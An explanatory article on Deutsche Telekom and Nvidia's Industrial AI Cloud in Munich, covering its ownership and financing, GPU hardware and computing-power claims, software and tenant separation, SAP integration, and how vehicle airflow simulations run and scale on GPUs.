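# Industrial workloads on the Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia Industrial AI Cloud in Munich

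## What the Munich cloud is and what it was meant to run

The Industrial AI Cloud is a computing service that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, runs from an underground data centre in Munich. It opened in February 2026 with nearly 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, which suits it to artificial intelligence, simulation and 3D graphics. Companies, research institutes and public bodies book time on these chips over a network instead of owning them. Telekom designed the service mainly to help manufacturers with work such as calculating the airflow around a car, laying out a factory on screen before building it, or teaching a robot to grip.

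Telekom and Nvidia usually call the site an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre that trains and runs AI models.

The site is a conversion. HypoVereinsbank, a Munich bank, used the data centre in the Tucherpark district until June 2024, according to Commerz Real's *Bavaria's first AI factory opens in Tucherpark* (2026). It dates from 1991 and covers 10,700 square metres on six basement levels. Water from the Eisbach, a stream beside it, cools the machines. DW's *Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?* (2026) puts the servers 30 metres below ground, in 14 pods of 512 GPUs each. (That makes 7,168, so either the pods do not hold all the chips or some had yet to arrive.)

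The Munich site is small by AI industry standards. heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half* estimated its power supply and cooling at 15 to 20 megawatts, which put it among the smaller AI data centres then planned for Germany. Telekom says the site raised Germany's AI computing power by about 50 percent. According to heise online, the baseline is the AI computing power that customers could book in Germany at the time, which would exclude machines that companies and universities keep for their own use.

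### Who does what, and who paid

The service carries Telekom's name but depends on several other companies. The investors in the site are Commerz Real, a German asset manager, and Hines, an international property investor. In October 2025 they leased the old data centre for 13 years to Polarise, a company founded in 2024 that builds and runs AI data centres. Polarise (2025) said it was responsible for the specialised infrastructure, including the overall concept, the high-density power supply and the layout of the racks. heise online reported that Polarise also installs and operates the hardware. Commerz Real calls T-Systems, Telekom's subsidiary for business customers, the anchor user. T-Systems takes the capacity, runs the cloud platform on it and sells the resulting service. Nvidia supplies the chips and much of the software that drives them.

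Deutsche Telekom first gave a less detailed division of labour in June 2025, when it listed its own responsibilities as data centres, operations, sales, security and AI solutions. Customers may notice little difference, since they deal with T-Systems. But a partner leases and equips the building that T-Systems calls "a Deutsche Telekom data center".

The project costs about €1 billion. Schindera called it "a one-billion-euro partnership" in Telekom's November 2025 announcement, *For a sovereign Germany*, and stressed that it was a purely private-sector initiative. In *We are building Europe's most modern AI factory*, Abolhassan (2025), the head of T-Systems, wrote that Telekom, T-Systems and Nvidia were investing the sum together. *ITC Giants Pair to Build Massive Sovereign German Data Center*, from Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, also described a joint investment of over €1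 billion.

Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said at a results briefing that month that Nvidia's share of the billion was "about half", while Telekom was paying for the data centre, connectivity, software, security and cloud infrastructure, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom's hot streak continues* (2025). Nvidia's half was probably the chips, though TelecomTV does not quote Höttges on whether Nvidia contributed money, hardware or something else. Either way, the billion includes both companies' contributions and covers more than the 10,000 chips.

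### Why a manufacturer would rent

According to T-Systems' product page, *Industrial AI Cloud*, customers use Telekom's computing power directly and pay for an amount that varies with the project, the volume of data and the complexity of the application. A large manufacturer could buy the same servers, but it would also need a building with enough power and cooling, and people who know how to run the machines. Telekom and its partners took about six months to get the Munich site ready, even though they started from an existing data centre.

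The case for renting is stronger when demand is uneven. Suppose a carmaker needs 500 GPUs for the three weeks before it settles the shape of a new car body, and 20 for the rest of the year. If it bought 500, most of them would sit idle for eleven months. A company that keeps its chips busy all year has much less reason to rent.

T-Systems also promised a start "without lead times" in its sales flyer *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025), and contrasted this with the AI gigafactories, a European Union programme of much larger data centres with a target date of 2027. T-Systems (2026) repeated the argument in a workshop flyer the following May and added that Europe's shortage of AI capacity would persist. Both flyers are marketing material, and the 2025 one advertises a "great price" without giving a figure.

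By June 2025 Deutsche Telekom was already offering Nvidia H100 GPUs for rent through its Open Telekom Cloud, which has data centres in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The Munich cloud added a far larger number of newer chips at one site, and a plan to run engineering software on them.

Telekom uses the word "sovereign" in nearly everything it publishes about the project. In its marketing, the word means roughly that the customer keeps control because the machines are in Germany, a European company runs them and European law applies. This is meant to reassure customers such as a firm that wants the computing power but does not want its most valuable data, such as drawings for an unreleased gearbox, on an American provider's servers. heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich* reported Telekom's stronger claim that German jurisdiction alone governs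 the services. The hardware, however, is not European. Höttges conceded at the November briefing that the chips are American and argued that, as long as Europe has none of its own, building with them is better than not building.

### The kinds of work in plain words

The uses that Telekom and Nvidia list for Munich draw on the GPU's ability to do many calculations at once. To brighten a photograph of 12 million pixels, for example, a computer calculates a new value for each pixel, and it can do each calculation without the results of the others. An ordinary processor has a small number of powerful cores and works through the pixels in relatively few streams, while a GPU works on thousands at once. Much of AI and engineering simulation can be divided in a similar way, although the pieces usually have to exchange results as they go.

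**Training** a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it gives good answers on examples. **Running** it, also called inference, means using the finished model on new data. To train a model to check weld seams, for example, a computer goes through perhaps 50,000 photographs that inspectors have marked "sound" or "cracked", compares the model's prediction with each mark and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The trained model can then classify a photograph of a new seam in a fraction of a second. Training a large model can occupy many GPUs for weeks and then ends, while running it takes little computing each time but continues for as long as the production line operates.

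A **simulation** calculates how something physical will behave from the equations that govern it. To find the airflow around a car's wing mirror, a program called a solver divides the surrounding air into millions of small cells. It calculates the pressure and speed in each cell from the neighbouring cells, moves forward a tiny step in time and repeats. The engineer can then find the drag without building the mirror. An AI model trained on finished simulations can estimate the result for a new shape much faster. It is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the solver.

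A **digital twin** is a computer model of a real product, machine or factory that its owner keeps updated to match the real thing. If workers move a conveyor belt two metres, the belt moves in the model too. Before ordering a new robot arm, a planner can place it in the model to see whether it would hit the belt. Each simulation is a single test, and planners can run many of them in the same twin. Robot training often combines twins and simulations. A virtual robot practises in a simulated hall, and its successes and failures become training examples for the model that controls it.

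### How the list of uses grew

Nvidia (2025) announced the project in Paris on 11 June 2025 as an "industrial AI cloud for European manufacturers" in Germany, without naming an operator. According to heise online, planning had begun only at Pentecost, which fell on 8 June that year. Nvidia said the cloud would serve manufacturing from end to end, covering design, engineering, simulation, digital twins of factories, and robotics. The announcement also cited results from BMW, Volvo Cars and others, including much faster airflow calculations, but these came from Nvidia hardware elsewhere, since the Munich machines did not yet exist.

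Telekom's role became public within days, along with a promise to finish the cloud by 2026 at the latest. The planned uses stayed the same, but the group of intended users was already growing. *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany's Sovereign AI*, Hacker's post on Nvidia's blog, named universities, research institutes and the Mittelstand (Germany's small and medium-sized firms) alongside large industry.

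On 4 November 2025 Höttges and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the project at a former gasometer in Berlin, with two federal ministers on the programme and an opening planned for the first quarter of 2026. Telekom now had concrete examples of what the cloud would run. Schindera's *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe* described planning factories as 3D digital twins, testing cars and aircraft in digital wind tunnels, virtual crash tests, and training robots in simulation. It also included two uses not specific to manufacturing: developing and running large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a joint platform with SAP, the German business-software company, for public institutions and security. Hacker's *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Industrial AI Cloud* extended the range to healthcare, energy and pharmaceutical companies. It also added molecular simulation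 and predictive maintenance, which means estimating from sensor data when a machine part will fail.

Most of this was still only intended. Schindera wrote that partners and customers had "expressed their interest" and said they were willing to use the site, and that crash tests "will also be possible". In Berlin, Höttges acknowledged the uncertainty and spoke of "testing the waters" to see whether Telekom could compete in this market at all.

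The cloud opened in early February 2026. In *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, Kühn announced for Telekom that the service was available to industry, start-ups, research and the public sector. He added quality inspection to the list of industrial uses and said Siemens was bringing its simulation programs to the site. But one of the first large projects he described was a language model. Leibniz University Hannover had hired Telekom to provide the computing for SOOFI, a research project to train an open model of about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with a focus on European languages and industrial applications. Telekom also used a chatbot example to illustrate the site's computing power, saying it was enough for all 450 million EU citizens to use one at once.

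Kühn also reported that existing customers were already using more than a third of the capacity, but did not specify which total Telekom meant. In its coverage of the opening, heise online reported that the first servers were rented out but the four computer rooms were "far from being fully completed". A third of the machines then running would be far fewer than a third of 10,000 GPUs.

The widest list of uses appeared four weeks later, in a March 2026 Telekom announcement about a partnership with the software company ServiceNow. In it, Langkamp repeated the factory twins, crash tests, wind tunnels and robot controls, then listed faster drug development, quicker processes in hospital emergency departments, automated services for citizens, and customers training and operating their own AI models. The intended users now included health and the defence industry.

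In nine months, a cloud for manufacturers had become a cloud for nearly anyone in Germany with a large computing job. The hardware made this easy because the same GPUs can calculate airflow and train a language model. Adding a workload to the list therefore takes software and a buyer, but no new building. T-Systems also had 10,000 chips to keep busy, and a language model that trains for weeks uses them more steadily than a series of separate engineering jobs. Langkamp wrote of what customers "can" do, and named no hospital, drug company or public authority that was doing it in Munich, so the March list is not a record of use.

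T-Systems has since described the typical uses more modestly. By November 2026, the product page listed quality assurance, predictive maintenance, digital twins and 3D simulation, automated logistics, and AI assistants for particular industries. The list did not include drug development or emergency departments, and it did not include crash tests by name. Telekom announced that month that it would double the number of chips because the first stage was full, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported.

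The main kinds of work differ in what a customer has to supply and what it gets back:

| Kind of work | What goes in | What the machines compute | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product simulation (wind tunnel, crash test) | A 3D shape, material data, speed or load | Airflow, or forces and deformation, in many small cells over time | Drag, pressure, damage |
| AI-assisted design | Many past designs with their simulation results | A surrogate model that links shape to result | Quick estimates for new shapes |
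| Factory digital twin | Building plans, machine models, production data | Movement of goods, machines and people in a virtual hall | A tested layout, with collisions and bottlenecks marked |
| Robot training | A robot model, a virtual workspace, recorded movements | Many practice attempts and the lessons from them | Control software to try on a real robot |
| Quality inspection and predictive maintenance | Marked photographs or sensor readings | Patterns that point to a defect or a coming failure | A verdict on each part, or a warning |
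| Training a language model | Very large amounts of text | Repeated predictions of the next piece of text, with corrections | A model that can answer and write |
| Running an AI assistant | A question and relevant documents | The trained model's response | An answer or a draft |

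## The machines and the software layers a job runs on

Jobs as different as a crash simulation and a chatbot reach the Munich machines in much the same way. For example, a hypothetical pump maker wants an AI model that recognises worn bearings. It has 40 terabytes of vibration recordings and thermal images from pumps in the field, along with repair reports that show which bearings failed. To train the model, the company has to work out how many GPUs it needs, book them, send the data, wait until the machines are free, run the training and fetch the result.

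### From request to result

T-Systems' *Industrial AI Cloud workshop* helps companies make this estimate. After an introductory call, T-Systems looks at the company's existing AI work and translates its plans into "concrete GPU demand". Such a number usually comes from a trial run. If one GPU needs two hours to process one percent of the pump maker's data, one pass through all of it takes 200 GPU-hours, and 20 passes, a plausible number for training, take 4,000. On 64 GPUs, that would take 62.5 hours if the work divided perfectly. GPUs always lose some time exchanging results, however, and at 80 percent efficiency the job takes about 78 hours.

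*Germanys first AI factory for manufacturing* (Abolhassan, 2026) lists three ways to use the service. Customers can rent bare computing power, combine it with ready-trained models, or have T-Systems run a complete AI service for them. The pump maker might adapt a ready-trained image model, which usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

Transferring the data can take longer than the training. Schindera gave the site's connection as four fibre lines of "400 GB", which almost certainly means 400 gigabits per second each. Together they could carry the pump maker's 40 terabytes in under four minutes. But the company's own line is much slower, and the upload would take 3.7 days at one gigabit per second or about nine hours at ten. Customers therefore have good reason to start the upload well before their GPU booking begins. Telekom sells help with connecting and migrating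 to the cloud.

In Munich the data goes into a store of about 20 petabytes, or two terabytes for each GPU. Five hundred customers with as much data as the pump maker would fill it. To read 40 terabytes twenty times in 78 hours, the store has to deliver a steady 2.8 gigabytes per second. At half that speed, the GPUs would be idle half the time, and the customer would still pay for them.

During training, each of the 64 GPUs holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the recordings. After every small batch, the GPUs combine their corrections so the copies stay identical. A well-run job saves its state regularly, perhaps once an hour, because a single failed GPU can stop all 64. The finished model might be a four-gigabyte file, which takes about half a minute to send back, even over the slow line.

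### Two kinds of server

The first stage of the Munich cloud has more than a thousand servers of two types. A DGX B200 holds eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which Nvidia built mainly for training and running large AI models. An RTX PRO server typically holds up to eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which can also render 3D graphics. In November 2026 Telekom announced that it would add the B300, an upgraded B200.

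Nvidia's specifications give roughly the following values for each GPU. A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second, and the number of bits shows how precisely the chip stores each number. For low precisions, Nvidia often advertises higher speeds that assume the chip can skip many numbers because they are zero. The table gives the speeds without this shortcut.

| Per GPU | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 | B300 |
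|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 180 GB | 96 GB | 270 to 288 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs in the server | 1.8 TB/s | 0.13 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Ray-tracing hardware for 3D graphics | No | Yes | No |
| 64-bit speed (teraflops) | 37 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 32-bit speed | 75 | 120 | 75 |
| 16-bit speed | 2,250 | 500 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit speed | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
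| 4-bit speed | 9,000 | 2,000 | about 14,000 |
| Best suited to | Training large models, 64-bit solvers | Graphics, digital twins, robot simulation, smaller AI models | Training and running large models |

Memory limits the size of the model a job can use. Abolhassan wrote that customers can train models of 700 billion parameters or more in Munich. In 16-bit numbers, a 700-billion-parameter model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which nearly fills the memory of the eight GPUs in one DGX B200. Training needs much more, because the GPUs also store a correction and running averages for every parameter. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or 11.2 terabytes in all, which requires at least 63 B200 GPUs before any training data is loaded.

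When a model is spread over that many chips, they have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the links between them matter as much as their computing speed. The GPUs inside a DGX B200 communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and those in different servers communicate over InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers. According to Abolhassan, InfiniBand connects the 512 GPUs in each pod, which he calls a SuperPod. One pod has about 92 terabytes of GPU memory, which is ample for a 700-billion-parameter model.

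RTX PRO GPUs have no NVLink and exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards, at about a fourteenth of NVLink's speed. This hardly matters for a job that fits on one card. Rendering a virtual factory for a planner to walk through requires tracing how light bounces off machines and floors, and the B200 lacks the special hardware for that. Omniverse, Nvidia's software for such scenes, is therefore suited mainly to the RTX PRO servers. The pump maker's model involves no graphics and would run on either type, though the B200 would be better for training it on 64 GPUs, which exchange corrections after every batch.

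Telekom does not appear to have published how many of each it installed, but the pods allow an estimate. The 14 pods that DW counted would hold 7,168 GPUs, and heise online described the hardware as a mix of DGX B200 SuperPods and separate RTX PRO servers. If the pods hold only B200s, about 2,800 of the 10,000 chips would be RTX PRO. The split can't be worked out from the number of servers, since both types usually hold eight GPUs. T-Systems may have changed the mix since, and had a reason to, as Abolhassan said in November that the cards "of the other class" were harder to sell than the Blackwell chips. He presumably meant the RTX PRO, although both types belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

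Dutch IT Channel's *T-Systems kiest voor het partner-ecosysteem bij uitrol AI Cloud* reports that Nvidia pays for the chips, while T-Systems has the exclusive right to use and operate them. It attributes this to Björn Weidenmüller, who is in charge of bringing the service to market at T-Systems.

The size of the planned doubling is unclear. Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* that it would cost just under €250 million and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts, but Telekom did not give the exact number of chips or the delivery date. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, so 10,000 more GPUs would need about 17.5 megawatts before cooling. The existing machines probably need well over ten megawatts, which would bring the total above 20. Either the doubling starts from fewer than 10,000 chips, or the 20 megawatts do not cover the whole site.

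### The advertised 0.5 exaflops

Telekom gives the computing power of the first stage as 0.5 exaflops, or half a billion billion calculations per second. Its launch releases do not give the numerical precision of those calculations, which makes the figure hard to interpret because a B200 is about 240 times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones.

Divided among 10,000 GPUs, 0.5 exaflops comes to 50 teraflops each. That is more than a B200 manages in 64-bit and less than it manages in 32-bit. Multiplying the speed of each chip by the number of chips gives these totals, in exaflops:

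| Precision | 7,168 B200 and 2,832 RTX PRO | If all 10,000 were B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32-bit | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 16-bit | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 8-bit | 35 | 45 |
| 4-bit | 70 | 90 |

No row gives exactly 0.5 exaflops, and only the 64-bit and 32-bit totals come close. The closest match is the 32-bit speed of the 7,168 B200s alone, 0.54 exaflops, which may be a coincidence. A comparison on T-Systems' product page also suggests high precision. It equates the site with 2.3 million standard desktop computers. If that comparison rests on the same 0.5 exaflops, each desktop would manage about 217 gigaflops (billions of calculations per second), a reasonable 64-bit speed for an office computer's processor.

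heise online described the 0.5 exaflops as computing power "for AI algorithms". That is probably wrong, since AI models mostly run in 16 bits or fewer, where the site would be at least 35 times faster. Telekom's claim that all 450 million EU citizens could use a chatbot at once also needs the higher speeds. A language model does about two calculations per parameter for each word fragment it produces. Shared among 450 million people, 0.5 exaflops would give each of them about one fragment every 15 seconds from a small model of eight billion parameters. At the 8-bit speed, it would be almost five per second, at least on paper. So Telekom seems to have advertised its AI data centre with a number that greatly understates it for AI. The number is also useless for comparisons with sites whose owners count in 8-bit or 4-bit.

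The slow rows of the table matter because solvers need precise numbers. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and a 16-bit number only two or three. Normal air pressure is about 100,000 pascals, and near that value the 16-bit format most common in AI training can store 99,840 and 100,352 but nothing in between. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour raises the pressure of the air it pushes against by only about 460 pascals, so rounding would erase most of the pressure pattern over the bodywork. At the same pressure, neighbouring 32-bit values are less than a hundredth of a pascal apart.

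This is enough for many airflow calculations, especially if the solver stores only the difference from normal pressure. Other calculations need more precision. A crash simulation may take more than 100,000 tiny steps, each starting from the rounded result of the one before. Small errors can build up, or a change can be too small to alter the stored number when it is added. Engineers therefore often keep 64-bit for such work, or use it only for the sensitive parts. A neural network tolerates lower precision better because each answer depends on many numbers, the rounding errors partly cancel, and training can correct for some of the rest.

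Nvidia gave the B300 more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic than the B200 but cut its 64-bit speed to about a thirtieth of the B200's. Even 10,000 B300s would add less than five percent to the Munich site's 64-bit computing power. Nvidia's software can recover part of the loss by imitating 64-bit arithmetic with several less precise calculations, but this helps mainly when multiplying large matrices. The B200s of the first stage will probably remain the better choice for manufacturers whose solvers need 64-bit precision.

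### From the chips up to the scheduler

Few customers write instructions for the GPU themselves. The lowest layer they are likely to notice is CUDA-X, Nvidia's collection of ready-made routines for tasks such as solving large systems of equations, analysing vibrations or running a neural network. When the pump maker's program splits a vibration recording into its frequencies, it calls one of these routines. Engineering programs such as Siemens's Simcenter can also use such routines. The routines work only on Nvidia's chips, so a company that builds its software on them cannot easily move it to another manufacturer's chips.

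Nvidia AI Enterprise, the next layer, is a paid package of tools for building and running AI models. Customers mainly get maintenance from it. An AI program depends on dozens of components, and a new version of one can break another. Nvidia tests the combinations, supplies security updates and answers support calls. Hacker listed AI Enterprise and Omniverse as part of the Munich platform from the start.

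T-Systems names Run:ai, from a company Nvidia bought in 2024, as the scheduler that decides which job runs where. Suppose the pump maker has rented 112 GPUs and its design department is using 64 of them. The bearing job also needs 64, but only 48 are free. Those 48 would stand idle if the job held them while waiting for 16 more, so the scheduler starts it only when all 64 are available. In the meantime, it can run small jobs on the free GPUs or split one GPU among several users. It can also let one department borrow another's unused share, then pause the borrower's job when the owner needs the GPUs back. A paused job loses any work done since its last saved state, which is another reason to save often.

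Setting job priorities involves a trade-off. If small jobs keep taking chips as they become free, the bearing job, which needs 64, may never start. If the scheduler reserves chips for it, some stand idle. A company can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by running large jobs at night or over the weekend.

When the cloud is sold out, a new customer has to wait for another to leave or for the B300s to arrive, regardless of the lead times T-Systems once promised. The scheduler does not control this queue. In September 2026 the Munich cloud was using more than 60 percent of its capacity, according to *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026), an investor news item. TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* reported that the Blackwell capacity had sold out, and by November Abolhassan was describing the whole site as sold out. Sold-out capacity can still sit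 idle. A customer who reserves 64 GPUs and uses them only during office hours leaves them idle for about three quarters of the week, and nobody else can book them.

### Keeping customers apart

Two competitors may well have jobs in neighbouring racks. Neither should be able to read the other's drawings, slow down its calculations or even find out that the other is there. The industry calls each of them a tenant.

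Many AI clouds start and supervise their programs with Kubernetes, a free system that Google originally developed. Its control plane accepts commands and records what is running on which server. An operator can put all tenants on one control plane and give each a labelled compartment called a namespace. This is cheap but separates tenants only weakly. The software company vCluster warns in *DGX SuperPOD Kubernetes for AI Cloud Providers* that tenants can see internal parts of the platform and that one fault can affect all of them. The operator can instead build a complete Kubernetes installation for each tenant. This separates tenants well but ties up servers for administration and, according to vCluster, delays a new customer's start by weeks.

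vCluster sells a compromise. Each tenant gets its own control plane, but this runs as a small program alongside the others on shared administrative servers. As vCluster describes it, a new tenant receives its own command interface, its own database of running jobs and its own access rights within minutes. The tenant's jobs then run on DGX servers that no other tenant uses, with separate network and storage connections. If the pump maker's administrator deletes every job by mistake, only the pump maker's jobs are gone. For customers who need less than a whole server, the operator can divide one into several virtual machines, an option that vCluster's *Press and Media Resources* lists along with automatic separation of the tenants' networks.

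All of this describes the product in general, and comes from a company with an interest in making the alternatives look bad. In October 2026, vCluster Labs announced in *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026) that it had helped Telekom put Nvidia's DSX OS into operation in Munich, so that any organisation could get its own private AI cloud. DSX OS is Nvidia's software for running an AI data centre as a service. The product is new. *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a July project that two other companies called among the first of its kind. The first tenants in Munich had arrived eight months before vCluster's announcement, and T-Systems may have separated them more simply, for example by giving each its own servers.

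Operators will soon have more choice in this layer. In November, NVIDIA (2026) announced two open-source projects for building and running Kubernetes services on GPU servers.

Tenants that are "private" in this sense still share a building, a network and the administrative servers, and T-Systems' administrators oversee all the tenants. A wrong network setting could open a path between two tenants. If T-Systems failed to wipe a server between customers, the next one might find leftover data. Even the best separation does not protect against a stolen password. In June 2026, T-Systems was adding its own open-source tool for managing identities and access rights, its Dutch managing director, Emily Glastra, told Dutch IT Channel.

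### T Cloud, SAP and the two Deutschland-Stacks

Most of a manufacturer's data and programs do not need a GPU and can stay on ordinary servers, which T-Systems offers as part of its T Cloud range. Abolhassan listed T Cloud Public, Private and Sovereign, and the Munich service as a fourth, T Cloud Industrial AI. A customer can keep its databases in one of the first three and send only the heavy calculations to Munich. Deutsche Telekom announced an arrangement of this sort for Volkswagen, in which T-Systems would run a private cloud at the carmaker's own locations, with access to the GPUs in Munich.

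SAP provides the layer used after the calculation finishes. Many manufacturers keep their orders, inventory, invoices and maintenance plans in SAP programs. The SAP Business Technology Platform (SAP BTP) is a set of tools for building additional applications and connecting them to these records.

Suppose the pump maker's finished model analyzes a new recording and estimates an 83 percent probability of bearing damage in pump 4711. An application on SAP BTP could look up the pump in the maintenance records and, if no repair is already planned, create a maintenance notification with the recording attached. It would then check the stock of spare bearings and, if there are none, prepare an order for a buyer to approve. A planner would set the repair date. After the repair, the technician would enter whether the bearing was worn, and that entry would become a new training example for the model.

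The GPU is busy for only a fraction of a second in this chain. The rest is database work for ordinary processors. The hard part is often the tedious job of matching records, because the sensor system may identify the pump by its network address while SAP uses its serial number. The company could program the connection itself, but SAP BTP saves some of that work with ready-made interfaces and existing user permissions, which prevent a mechanic's application from approving purchases. It also keeps the additions outside the core SAP system, which makes later updates easier. A company that does not use SAP gains much less from BTP.

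Companies can also tie the Munich models to their business processes through platforms other than SAP. In June 2026 SupplyOn, a network that 140,000 industrial companies use to handle their supply chains, began connecting its platform to the cloud so that AI agents could take over some supply chain tasks, according to WebWire's *T-Systems and SupplyOn Bring AI to Europe's Supply Chains*.

Telekom and SAP call their combined offer the "Deutschland-Stack". In a stack, each layer uses the one below. According to Kühn, T-Systems provides the infrastructure and the platform, including T Cloud, and SAP adds SAP BTP and its business and AI applications on top. Kühn did not say which data centre runs SAP's part. Telekom and SAP first planned the stack for public institutions and security, and Kühn added industry and smaller companies. T-Systems now uses "Germany stack" more loosely, for everything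 from the network connection to the finished application, with Siemens among the partners.

The German government also has a programme called the Deutschland-Stack, a plan for a common set of technical building blocks with open standards. It is meant to let federal, state and local authorities exchange data and depend less on foreign suppliers. In Telekom's launch release, Kühn introduced the Telekom and SAP product and referred readers to a glossary, but the glossary entry under that name describes the government's programme. The shared name does not make the commercial product part of that programme, and a town hall buying it would have to check separately whether it meets the programme's standards.

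## Simulating and testing vehicles and other products

Carmakers use airflow simulations to settle much of a new car's shape before anyone builds a model for the wind tunnel. There are many published measurements of how fast GPUs run these simulations, but most come from companies that sell the chips, the software or the computing time, and the best-known ones are older than the Munich cloud.

### From a car body to a drag figure

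*The First OpenFOAM HPC Challenge (OHC-1)* (Lesnik, Olenik and Wasserman, 2026) reports the results of 12 organisations in a contest among users of OpenFOAM, a free airflow solver. The contest is a good guide to the simulation steps because everyone had to simulate the same car.

The work starts with the car's outer surface, which engineers export from the design files. The contest used DrivAer, a generic car that researchers and carmakers share so they can compare results. The surface has to be watertight, because simulated air would otherwise flow through any gap left between the bonnet and wing. Engineers also have to decide what to leave out. The contest car had closed cooling inlets and wheels that did not turn, whereas *DrivAerStar* (2025), a collection of 12,000 car simulations, included the engine bay and the cooling air that flows through it.

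Next, a meshing program fills the air around the car with cells. The contest offered ready-made meshes of 65, 110 and 236 million cells. The cells are large far from the car, where the airflow varies little, and tiny at the surface, where friction slows the air within a thin layer. If the cells there are too tall, the solver miscalculates the friction and the place where the flow breaks away from the body. Meshing often runs on ordinary processors and can take hours. Siemens described remeshing the surface, one part of this process, as a bottleneck for large, complex shapes. The 2606 release of Siemens's airflow solver, Simcenter STAR-CCM+, can split that step across up to 16 processor cores.

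The solver then applies two rules to every cell. As much air must leave as enters, since air barely compresses at these speeds, and the air's momentum can change only through what flows in and out and through the forces of pressure and friction. Because every cell depends on its neighbours, the solver starts with an estimate of the pressure everywhere, calculates the resulting air speeds, finds the cells where more air enters than leaves, adjusts the pressure and repeats. In the contest, it tracked six main numbers per cell, three for the air's velocity, one for pressure and two for turbulence. On the finest mesh, it had to update 1.4 billion numbers in every round.

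The two turbulence numbers simplify the calculation, because no practical mesh can capture every eddy around a car. The eddies range from the width of the boot to fractions of a millimetre. The contest used an averaged method, which replaces the eddies with an estimate of their mean effect and solves for one steady flow. An eddy-resolving method calculates the larger eddies as they form and drift away, and estimates only the small ones. *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (2025) describes eddy-resolving methods as more accurate, but they take much more computation because the solver has to follow the flow through time.

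A transient simulation calculates the flow in a series of time steps. At 140 kilometres per hour, the speed in the contest, air crosses a four-millimetre cell in about a tenth of a millisecond. If each step covers that much time, two seconds of flow take about 20,000 steps, and each step needs several rounds of correction.

At the end, the solver adds up the pressure and friction on every patch of the car's surface and takes the part of the force that points backwards. Engineers convert it into a drag coefficient, which lets them compare cars of different sizes at different speeds:

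drag force = ½ × air density × speed² × frontal area × drag coefficient

The contest's reference drag coefficient was 0.262. For a car with a frontal area of 2.2 square metres, that means a force of about 520 newtons at 140 kilometres per hour, and the engine has to supply about 20 kilowatts to overcome air resistance alone. The calculated value fluctuates from round to round, so participants averaged it. In one entry, they left out the first 1,264 rounds and got an average of 0.268. Lesnik and colleagues considered this reasonable agreement. Carmakers, however, often look for improvements of one or two thousandths, so they calculate the old and new shapes with the same settings and trust the difference more than either value.

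The computing time a run needs depends on the flow as well as the mesh. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026) is a dataset of eddy-resolving simulations of an aircraft set up for take-off and landing. Each case ran on 32 GPUs of the same Blackwell generation as Munich's and took an average of 432 GPU-hours, or 13.5 hours of elapsed time. The shortest took 24 GPU-hours and the longest 3,161, or about four days of elapsed time. When a wing meets the air at a steep angle, its wake can take far longer to settle into a reliable average. Trying the hardest case first would therefore help a company estimate its bill.

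### Where dividing the work stops paying

To spread a simulation over several chips, the solver cuts the mesh into blocks. Each chip calculates its own block and needs only the values along the borders from its neighbours. If the blocks were cubes, the contest's finest mesh would divide like this:

| Number of blocks | Cells in each block | Share of cells on a border |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one DGX B200) | 29.5 million | 2% |
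| 512 (one Munich pod) | 461,000 | 8% |
| 23,600 (processor cores) | 10,000 | 25% |

With smaller blocks, the chips spend more time exchanging border values. Lesnik and colleagues put the practical minimum at roughly 10,000 cells per processor core, although few entries used blocks that small.

GPUs reach their scaling limit at much larger block sizes, because each GPU needs a great many cells to keep its arithmetic units busy and every exchange adds a short delay, however little data it carries. Siemens measured STAR-CCM+ on car meshes of 57 and 106 million cells, using from 4 to 24 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. With 24 GPUs, the solver ran only about 3.7 times as fast as with four, an efficiency of 62 percent, up from 55 percent in an earlier release. Each of the 24 GPUs still had 2.4 or 4.4 million cells, depending on the mesh.

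The simplest remedy is to give each design fewer GPUs and run several designs at once. At 62 percent efficiency, running six designs one after another on 24 GPUs takes 1.6 times as long as running them side by side on four GPUs each. A Munich pod of 512 GPUs could simulate 64 car bodies at once, with eight GPUs each, and the jobs would hardly need to exchange data. So a large site is more useful to a carmaker for testing many shapes than for speeding up a single simulation.

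A solver does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so memory speed usually matters more than calculation speed. Among single servers in the contest, those whose processors had fast memory built into the package did best. A B200 reads its memory five times as fast as an RTX PRO 6000, so it should run large airflow cases faster even though its 32-bit arithmetic is slower.

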